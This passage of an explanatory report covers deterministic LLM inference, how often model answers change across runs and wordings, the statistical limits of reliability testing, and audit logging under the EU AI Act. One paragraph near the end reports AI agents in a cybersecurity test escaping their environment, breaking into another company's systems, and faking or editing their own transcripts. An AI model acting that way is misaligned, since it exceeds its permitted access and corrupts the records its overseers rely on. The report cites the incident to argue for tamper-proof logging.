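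The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable output. In one test by Gond and colleagues, 11 requests shared a server and only one needed to be repeatable. SGLang had to slow down the whole batch, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

An alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. After every few dozen tokens, it recomputes the latest ones in a group of fixed size, so that it always adds numbers in the same order. It releases the tokens that match. If one differs, it uses the recomputed token, discards what followed and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this check. With one such request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, almost as many as without determinism.

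CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. In one comparison with 32 requests, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Overall, CoRun was 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant mode. It suits large jobs that keep most of the places full. With a single active request, nearly all the computation goes to dummy requests, and CoRun is slower than the batch-invariant mode.

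The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 uses batch-invariant kernels throughout. According to Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Vosti*, it has two kernels for one of the slowest steps, one for a full processor and one for a partly idle one, and both add numbers in the same order. The server can therefore use whichever is faster without changing the result. The model's developers describe the remaining loss of speed in this step as negligible, but achieving this took far more engineering than most operators could manage.

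Even doubling the cost would hardly matter to an authority that spends two cents on computing for each file. The extra cost matters much more to a supplier with millions of customers, most of whom would not notice the benefit. Gond and colleagues suggest that the cost may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

### What Vosti proves

A server varies more than batch size. It may read a long prompt all at once or in pieces. It may also store intermediate results and reuse them when another request begins with the same text, or delete them and compute them again. Each of these choices can change the order of the additions.

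Qin and colleagues at Duke University therefore define determinism for the whole system. For a fixed model and configuration, if two requests have the same prompt and the same starting state for any random draws, the system must compute bitwise identical scores at every position that both answers reach. If one answer stops early, it must match the beginning of the other.

They then tested whether vLLM and SGLang meet this definition, using 784 pairs of computations for each model and setting. On Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in all 784 pairs. The fourth, SGLang with kernels written in the Triton language, matched in only 3 of the 384 pairs in which one computation read a text and the other generated it. On Gemma 3-4B, all four set-ups failed in every category.

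| Gemma 3-4B: pairs with identical scores | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt read in pieces (of 90) | Text read or generated (of 384) | Stored results reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 kernels | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton kernels | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, normal | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 kernels | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
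| SGLang, deterministic, Triton kernels | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

This is partly because some of Gemma's layers attend only to the most recent text. The FA3 kernels arrange the work differently depending on whether this limit matters for the longest text in the batch. A long request from one user can therefore change the order of the additions for another user's short request.

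The table overstates how much users would notice, because a single different bit in any score counts as a mismatch and most such differences would not change the chosen word. Qin and colleagues also say that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs. Still, a setting that makes one model deterministic may not do the same for another, so a buyer who needs determinism should test the model and hardware they will use.

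Vosti, the team's own system, comes with a proof in two parts. The first covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages the stored results. The team used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to prove that every stored result equals what the model would get by recomputing it from the start of the text. This holds when the server starts, and every later step preserves it, so the kernels always receive numbers that depend only on the request's own text.

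The second part covers the kernels. An analyser compares two runs of the same kernel, for example one with the request in a batch and one with the request alone. An automatic solver then proves that both runs perform the same operations on the request's numbers in the same order. The same operations on the same numbers give the same scores, so the two parts together establish determinism as the team defines it.

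The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and needed 65,000 lines of proof, which Verus checks in under a minute. The proof still assumes that the compiler and graphics processor work as expected and that the team correctly translated the statements linking the two parts. In tests on seven models, scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, which supports these assumptions.

Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it processes prompts more slowly. In a simulation of long working sessions, it was faster than those modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the normal modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It runs on a single graphics processor and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, a design that many of the largest models use.

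The proof does not establish whether the answers are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that gave every token a score of zero and always produced the same token would satisfy their definition.

### What an operator gains

After an incident, an investigator can replay the recorded case and get the same output. An engineer can rerun the case after attempting a repair and know that the repair caused any improvement.

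Repeatability also makes regression tests, which compare a system's results before and after a change, much more useful. Suppose an authority rewrites its instructions to the model and runs 10,000 old files through the model with each version. The new instructions change 50 decisions, and random variation changes another 200. Staff have to examine 250 differences and cannot tell from a single comparison which ones the new instructions caused. With repeatable output, they would have to examine only the 50.

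Finally, repeatable output gives identical files the same decision, so a claimant gains nothing by resubmitting the same file. In the earlier example of a benefit claim, the model approved the file 24% of the time at temperature 1. A claimant who submitted it five times would have a 75% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.75), which is unfair to someone who applied only once.

### How often answers change when the question does not

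Blair-Stanek and Van Durme made the best-known measurements on legal questions. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and summarised the facts and each side's arguments. For each case, they asked each of three models 20 times at temperature zero which party should win. They counted a model as unstable on a question if it did not name the same party every time.

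| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight each argument received. These cases were unusually hard, and answers to ordinary ones would probably vary less.

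The models in that study are old, but some newer ones still change their answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a contract supported a given statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. When they sent each request 12 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed its answer on any of 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 did on one and GPT-5.6 Terra did on six.

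Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had several language models rank households by need, using real records from homelessness services in St. Louis. The rankings were extremely inconsistent from one run to the next, and also differed between models and from the official scoring systems. The models were worse at predicting caseworkers' decisions than those systems, which did not predict them well either.

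Averages can hide this kind of instability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two other models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. The same model won overall in every run, but the verdicts on ten of the prompts varied between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes changed when researchers repeated a similar test without changing anything. They had deliberately chosen two closely matched models, so the figure would be lower where one answer is plainly better. A stable overall result may be enough for a buyer comparing products, but not for a claimant, who receives a single verdict.

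### The same wrong answer every time

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare an unstable model to James Shull, a judge in Virginia who lost his post after tossing a coin to decide a custody case. If he had instead ruled for whichever parent came first in the alphabet, any colleague could have reproduced the result, but that would not have made him a good judge. Likewise, a version of GPT-4o that always repeated its most common answer would probably still have agreed with the court only about half the time.

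Zhang and colleagues measured consistency and correctness separately. They asked each of 30 questions 12 times, presenting it in four ways. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Same answer all 12 times | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| Jev | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 19 | 2 |

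A buyer who chose by consistency alone would pick GPT-6 Astra over Claude Sonnet 5 and get more errors that recur every time. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models, but the pattern recurred for Jev and Sonnet on 93 further contracts. Jev was consistent on 84 and always wrong on 17 of those, while Sonnet was consistent on 76 and always wrong on six. Asking several times and taking the majority answer helped little, because this cannot correct an error the model makes every time. Robodebt was the same kind of repeatable error, and it shows how many people such an error can affect.

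Temperature zero, the most repeatable setting, can be less accurate than a higher temperature. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about documents and found that accuracy was highest above temperature zero in 40% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For most models, temperature zero could also increase the number of invented answers. The differences were usually modest, and choosing a better model mattered more than changing the temperature.

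Variation between runs can also be a useful warning. If a model favours one party in 14 runs and the other in six, a lawyer learns that the case is close, which a single repeatable answer would not show. In the 93 contracts, Sonnet was right on 92% of the questions where all its answers agreed, compared with 85% of answers overall. Jev's figures were 80% and 75%, so agreement is a fairly weak sign of correctness.

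On a deterministic server, an operator can run each file with ten recorded seeds at a temperature above zero. The ten answers may differ, and how much they differ shows how close the case is. An auditor can still reproduce every answer.

### When only the wording changes

A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but applicants describe the same situation in different words. One claimant writes "I stopped working in March" and another writes "I left my job in March". The system may approve the first claim and refuse the second, and it would repeat both decisions if the claims were resubmitted unchanged.

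Zhang and colleagues separated this effect from ordinary variation by comparing 12 identical requests with 12 that asked the same question but varied which other questions were visible, which answers were requested and in what order.

| Model | Same answer to 12 identical requests | Same answer to 12 varied requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Jev | 29 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 23 |
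| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 22 |

A buyer who only repeated identical requests would have considered Gemini perfectly consistent and Sonnet nearly so. Small changes in the request can also affect accuracy. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to put the answer they were interested in at the end of its response instead of the start, 14 of 90 answers changed, and 12 of those went from right to wrong.

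Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how often 25 models gave the same judgement of the same material when the instructions were repeated exactly and when they were reworded. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often answer one version of a question correctly but get another version with the same meaning wrong.

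Rewording does not always have a measurable effect. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on fictional cases based on Polish disability assessments. Putting a child's difficulties first instead of spreading them through the report made no significant difference, and neither did attaching a sadder photograph. But the models' ratings of how well a person functioned were not significantly related to their decisions about whether that person needed constant or long-term care. A test that only reordered the facts would have missed this inconsistency, which the 35 doctors and psychologists in the study also showed.

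An authority can test whether wording affects decisions by having people reword real claims in several ways without changing the facts, then counting how often the decision changes. Claimants can learn more about equal treatment from that figure than from a guarantee of bitwise identical scores.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Suppliers sometimes let customers fix the random seed. At temperature zero, the seed doesn't affect which words the model chooses, because it draws nothing at random. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme fixed the seed for GPT-4o, and its answers were still unstable on 43% of their questions.

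At higher temperatures, the seed fixes the draws but not the model's probabilities. In the benefit example, a draw below 0.665 produces "refuse" and one from 0.665 to 0.910 produces "approve", so if the seed gives a draw of 0.67, the model approves the claim. If the supplier then updates the model and the probability of "refuse" rises to 0.70, the same seed still gives 0.67, but the model refuses the claim.

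A change of hardware usually shifts the probabilities much less. But a long answer needs hundreds of draws, and a small shift can change the rest of the text if just one draw is close to a boundary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes a similar limit for training, where careful control of the seeds and settings gives repeatable results only on a particular platform and software release. Systems built for determinism also have this limit. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for CoRun excludes changes to the hardware, the kernels, the number format and the way the model is divided among processors, and Vosti's proof applies only to a fixed configuration.

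Customers may not know that a model has changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the model name "jev-latest", which refers to whichever version is current, and did not record which version answered in its main runs. An operator who needs to replay an answer years later must archive the weights and software and keep compatible hardware, or have a contract that requires the supplier to do so. A logged seed is useful only with all three.

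## Can testing show that errors are rare enough?

Replaying a logged case shows what a model did in that case, but not how often it is wrong. To estimate its error rate, an organisation has to run the model on many cases and count the errors. The rarer the errors must be, the more cases the test needs, and for the most critical functions it needs far more than an organisation could run.

### The limit after a perfect test

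Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that passes them all may simply have been lucky, so statisticians ask how high *p* could be before such luck becomes implausible. At the usual 95% confidence, the limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

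(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With a single failure in *n* tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*.

A catastrophic failure in an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying continuously about 340 years.

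To show that fewer than one in a thousand of its decisions are wrong, a benefits authority needs to check only about 3,000 files and find no errors. One official could do this in about a year, at half an hour per file. But if the authority makes ten million decisions, an error rate of one in a thousand means 10,000 wrong ones. Testing can establish the error rate in this case, but someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

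*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind such a calculation. The test must contain each kind of case in the same proportion as in service, the outcomes must be independent, the system must stay the same, and whoever judges the results must recognise every failure.

### Two arguments from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues against relying on testing alone. Its example is a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If ten copies that just met this limit ran side by side, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

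They also examined a shortcut. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

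The number of bugs in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. Tests designed to provoke failures are therefore useful for repairs, but their results do not show how often users will see a failure.

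Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how confident an observer can reasonably be in a program. Someone who knows only that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or very good reasons to trust the program beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also considered redundancy and good engineering practice, as they recall in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Combining these with tests supported stronger claims, but the claims often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what was needed.

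Littlewood and Strigini say their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. People still often cite the paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

### How aircraft software gets approved anyway

Regulators do not require the three billion hours of testing. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and lets developers follow the graded process of standards such as DO-178C instead. The FAA treats its numerical targets as aids to engineering judgement and also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. DO-178C gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that these methods did not "provide results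 in which confidence can be placed".

This leaves a puzzle, because reviews and tests of correctness do not measure a failure rate. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains the connection with a simple bound:

P(software fails) ≤ P(it has a flaw) × P(it fails, if it has a flaw)

Nuclear regulators assume that a reactor's protection software has a flaw, and typically require enough random testing to show that it will fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators instead assume that flawed software will fail, and rely on the development process to make a flaw very unlikely.

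Rushby doubts that this process achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Several incidents involved software that had flown far fewer hours than that, which suggests a rate of perhaps one failure in ten million hours, or worse. Even so, Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, which fits Rushby's earlier observation that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and not from programming mistakes.

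The aviation argument usually does not apply to a trained network. If the network misclassified even one test image, it has a flaw, so the first factor is 1 and testing alone must show that errors are rare enough. The corrected collision-avoidance networks are an exception, because engineers checked every point on their grid.

### Four complications with learned models

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) claims that only statistical analysis can establish whether an AI system works well, partly because engineers cannot repair an individual error by adjusting the weights. Engineers have proved properties of small networks and corrected others with a table, so the claim is too broad, but it fairly describes camera networks and language models. The assumptions behind 3/*n* are especially hard to meet for these systems.

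The test data may differ from what the model encounters in service. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten real questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, the model will get about 13% wrong. If only half resemble the easier set, it will get about 27% wrong. Running more questions in the wrong proportions narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate. An assessor who knows the real proportions can weight the results to match, and can then test more of the difficult cases without skewing the estimate. But weighting can't account for kinds of cases that the test left out.

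Errors also come in clusters. Suppose an authority tests 3,000 files, 30 from each of 100 employers, and finds no errors. If the model either understands an employer's payslips or misreads all of them, the files count as only 100 independent tests. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 3%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give. Machines in motion have a similar problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a system's inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. In the worst case, more testing adds no evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if results are strongly correlated, a system that misses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands may be almost certain to pass every test, however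 many there are.

An enemy or a fraudster can choose inputs that cause errors. A target classifier that is wrong about one aircraft in 1,000 in tests may be wrong every time about an aircraft with a particular pattern on its wings. If the enemy discovers the pattern, it can put it on all its aircraft, and the measured rate will no longer predict how often the classifier is wrong in use. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

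Finally, people may not agree on the right answer. If a model gets three files in 3,000 wrong and the reviewers wrongly fault 1% of the rest, they will report about 33 errors, about 30 of which are their own mistakes. Reviewers can also make the model look better than it is by missing errors. In one study that Zhao describes, people checking language models' answers missed some, particularly on hard questions. An authority therefore cannot verify an error rate of one in a thousand unless its reviewers make mistakes considerably less often than that, or several of them settle each disputed file.

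### A certificate for models nobody can inspect

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a statistical certificate that does not require access to a model's weights. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the system must tolerate, such as sun glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then have to show that the system stays below that limit. Separating the two steps is sensible. As Levy and Perl point out, the EU's AI Act requires evidence that high-risk systems are safe but does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

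Their measuring tool, RoMA, works as follows for a camera that detects pedestrians:

1. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and creates many random variations within the permitted disturbance.
2. For each variation, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if necessary transforms them so that they do.
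4. From their average and spread, it calculates the probability that a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold.

An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

RoMA uses the bell curve to calculate tiny probabilities from few samples. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the average, the curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even though no tested variation failed. But a thousand variations mostly produce scores near the average, so they cannot confirm that the scores still follow the curve six standard deviations out, where the failures are.

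The evidence so far concerns much larger probabilities. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. When language models were given text with random typing errors, the estimates were accurate to within 0.17 percentage points, even though the scores often did not fit the bell curve. These are good results for estimating a failure rate of several per cent.

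Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an emergency braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured failure rate for the system. One would be hard to get, because their formula, Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. Checking that many images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years.

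The certificate also covers less than its name suggests. The method starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect conditions could still score very well on the other nine. The method also assumes that disturbances are random rather than hostile. An authority could use the certificate to check tolerance of glare or dirt, but would need a separate test of ordinary accuracy.

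### Conformal prediction with nine files

Conformal prediction, which Levy and Perl suggest exploring, turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time. It does not assume a bell curve.

Suppose a benefits authority wants a share of 80%. It takes nine old files whose right answers it knows and notes the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each:

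0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76, 0.64, 0.45, 0.22, 0.08

The eighth-highest value is 0.22, so the authority keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.22. For a new claim, the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.67, "approve" 0.24 and "refer" 0.09. The set contains "refuse" and "approve", and an official has to choose between them. If the model gave "approve" a probability of 0.95, the set would contain only "approve".

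This reasoning does not depend on how the model works. If the new file comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability the model gives to its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of ranking in the top eight, in which case the set includes the right answer. The guarantee is the same for a bad model as for a good one, but the bad model's sets are larger and less useful.

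The guarantee is an average over all claims. If one claimant in ten had irregular wages, the sets could contain the right answer for only 35% of those claimants and 85% of claimants with steady wages, and the average would still be 80%. The guarantee also does not apply separately to claims with a single answer in the set. If the authority decided those claims automatically, and they made up half of all claims, up to 40% of the automatic decisions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

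Conformal prediction's guarantee can also fail if the claims shift, for example after a change in the law. The method still needs data. To include the right answer in 99.9% of cases, the authority needs at least 999 old files, because with fewer the method has to keep every possible answer. For an error rate of one in a billion, it would need about a billion files.

### Ways to manage with fewer tests

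Supporters of testing answer that no engineer relies on tests alone. Earlier evidence can strengthen a short test, and conservative methods combine the two by assuming the worst about whatever the assessor does not know. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that assessors who try to use incomplete records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Its example is a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may continue. A log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions, but not which were false alarms and which were missed dangers.

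Simulation can supply the hours. A thousand computers, each simulating flight 1,000 times faster than real time, would cover three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this progress, but note that the test equipment and the program that judges the results may themselves be wrong. If the system under test is a neural network that processes camera images, it may also respond differently to simulated rain than to real rain.

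Redundancy is less effective in practice than calculations that assume independent failures suggest. Butler and Finelli consider a system that takes a majority vote among three programs, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the programs run once a second and fail independently, two will fail together about once in 93 million hours. If they always fail on the same inputs, the system fails about every 280 hours. The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, compared 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others and separate teams make mistakes on the same ones.

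Using different designs can still help, and Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, treat it as protection against one design being much worse than expected. Rushby makes a stronger case for pairing a complex system with a very simple monitor. If a learned controller fails once in 1,000 uses and the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of containing any flaw, a failure that the monitor is meant to catch gets through at most once in ten million uses. The two probabilities can be multiplied here because a flawless monitor works on hard inputs as well as easy ones.

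Developers can gather the evidence in service by releasing a system gradually. A car manufacturer might sell 100 cars, wait, and sell 1,000 more only if the first ones perform well. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme of this kind that limits the number of people at risk while confidence is low. This approach depends on noticing failures, which can be difficult. When a monitor makes a car brake, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. An authority that wrongly refuses a claim may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals.

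### Which targets are within reach

The table applies the 3/*n* rule to some targets in the four sectors. Since armed forces publish no maximum error rate, the figure for air defence is only an example.

| Function | Target | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, DAL A | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| Flight, DAL C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| Robot stop in frequent use, SIL 2 | 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours |
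| Robot stop in rare use, SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| Friendly aircraft taken for an enemy | 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters |
| Benefit decision | 1 in 1,000 files | 3,000 files |

In aviation, testing can show that errors are rare enough for level C but not for level A. A hundred airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could run a network in the background without it affecting the flight. In one year they would collect the 300,000 hours needed for level C. Level B would take 100 times as long. The present plan to admit learned components only up to level C therefore roughly matches what operators could measure.

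Factories are better placed to run such tests. A manufacturer can send dummies into a robot's cell 3,000 times within a few weeks, varying their posture and the lighting. For a function in constant use, 1,000 robots could accumulate three million hours in about four months, although identical cells would make the results less independent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels.

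Armed forces can record thousands of encounters with their own aircraft in peacetime, so they can measure how often a classifier mistakes a friend for an enemy. They have far fewer recordings of enemy aircraft, and the enemy will change its behaviour once war starts. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In combat, though, a classifier's measured error rate is reliable only while the enemy behaves as it did in the test.

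Public authorities can reach their targets more easily than the other sectors, provided they can agree on the right answers. They have millions of old files and can test a model on them without affecting anyone. But a random sample may include too few files from the people most at risk to measure the error rate for them. If 5% of claimants have irregular wages, a sample of 3,000 files includes only about 150 of theirs. Even if the model gets all 150 right, its error rate for that group could be as high as one in 50. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the authority would have to test the model on 3,000 of the group's files and find no errors.

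## Can records show why a model decided as it did?

Even if an authority can show that fewer than one in a thousand of its decisions are wrong, it may still owe an answer to a claimant whose case it got wrong. The error rate doesn't explain what happened in that case. Good records can establish what the system did, and a well-prepared operator can reproduce it. Records are much weaker evidence of why the system behaved that way, because a model's written reasoning often leaves out what caused the answer, and tools for reading its internal activity are still unreliable.

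### What a usable record contains

Suppose a language model reads a benefit claim, looks up guidance, queries a database and recommends a decision to an official. An auditor would need at least the following.

| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time and case number | To match the entry to the claimant's letter |
| Model version and a hash of the weights | To identify the exact model, even if the supplier reuses the name |
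| Software, hardware and number format | To rebuild the configuration |
| Full prompt, including the authority's standing instructions | To see everything the model received |
| Text of each retrieved document | Because the original may have changed since |
| Sampler state: temperature, seed and position in the random sequence | To repeat the same draws |
| Output, including any written reasoning | To compare with a replay |
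| Tool calls and the replies to them | To see what the model looked up or changed |
| What the official saw and did, and when | To tell a review from a click |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model's file would give a completely different hash.

It is easy to forget to log the text of documents a model retrieves. Suppose a model refused an applicant with €11,000 in savings when the guidance set a limit of €10,000, and the authority later raised the limit to €12,000. If the log held only the guidance page's address, the correct refusal would look wrong because the page would now show the new limit.

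A vision network's record has fewer items but needs far more storage. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6.2 MB, so a camera that takes 30 a second fills roughly 670 GB an hour. The text records of ten million benefit claims, at 80 kB each, would need only 800 GB. An aircraft could keep the last few minutes in a loop and save them permanently when something goes wrong. Ordinary video compression changes the pixels slightly, so the recorder has to keep the exact numbers the network received for an investigator to replay them. It should also keep the network's scores, because an investigator would interpret "runway" at 0.51 very differently from "runway" at 0.99.

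### A log that reveals later changes

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. A hash chain exposes such edits because each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the previous entry's hash.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so suppose each entry is a two-digit number and its hash is the last two digits of

7 × previous hash + entry

The chain starts from zero. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the first entry from 12 to 13.

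| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends refusal | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Official accepts | 35 | 84 + 35 = 119, so 19 | 91 + 35 = 126, so 26 |
| Letter goes out | 58 | 133 + 58 = 191, so 91 | 182 + 58 = 240, so 40 |

An auditor who had noted the final hash, 91, would recalculate the chain, get 40 and know that something had changed. A forger could beat this simple formula by also changing the second entry to 28, which brings its hash back to 19. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can find such a replacement in practice.

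The chain gives no protection if the forger can also rewrite all the hashes, as a database administrator might. The authority therefore has to put the latest hash somewhere the administrator cannot reach. It could send the hash to an outside timestamp service every night, or print it on the claimant's letter.

Even then, a hash chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it was written. The entry may have been false from the start, or the software may never have recorded the event. This matters more when the system under audit can write to its own records. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, using about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes METR's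 finding that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes in places. The fakes were all small, but METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed. A separate program that the agents could not tamper with should therefore have written the log.

### What Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires

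Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits count as high-risk. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

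Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a benefits system has to work out which events are relevant. It could reasonably conclude that the full prompt is relevant, but the article does not state this.

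Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for decisions that people may contest years later. People accused under the Robodebt scheme were told to produce payslips up to five years old. An authority that deleted its own logs after six months could not have explained most of those demands.

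The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and Article 12 does not apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety law. Armed forces and aviation authorities must therefore set their own logging requirements.

ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging in AI systems, could fill in some of the detail. It describes common logging capabilities and a structure for the information, and is meant for use alongside a risk management process. National standards bodies received a draft to vote on in 2025, and European standards bodies planned to adopt the standard in support of Article 12. Even a complete log of this kind would not have to contain a reason for any decision.

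### Replaying a decision

To replay a refusal, an auditor loads the archived weights, checks their hash, restores the software and settings, and enters the recorded prompt and documents. If the model used other programs, the auditor supplies their recorded replies instead of contacting the live systems, so that the replay doesn't, for example, send a second payment. On a deterministic server, the new output should match the original exactly.

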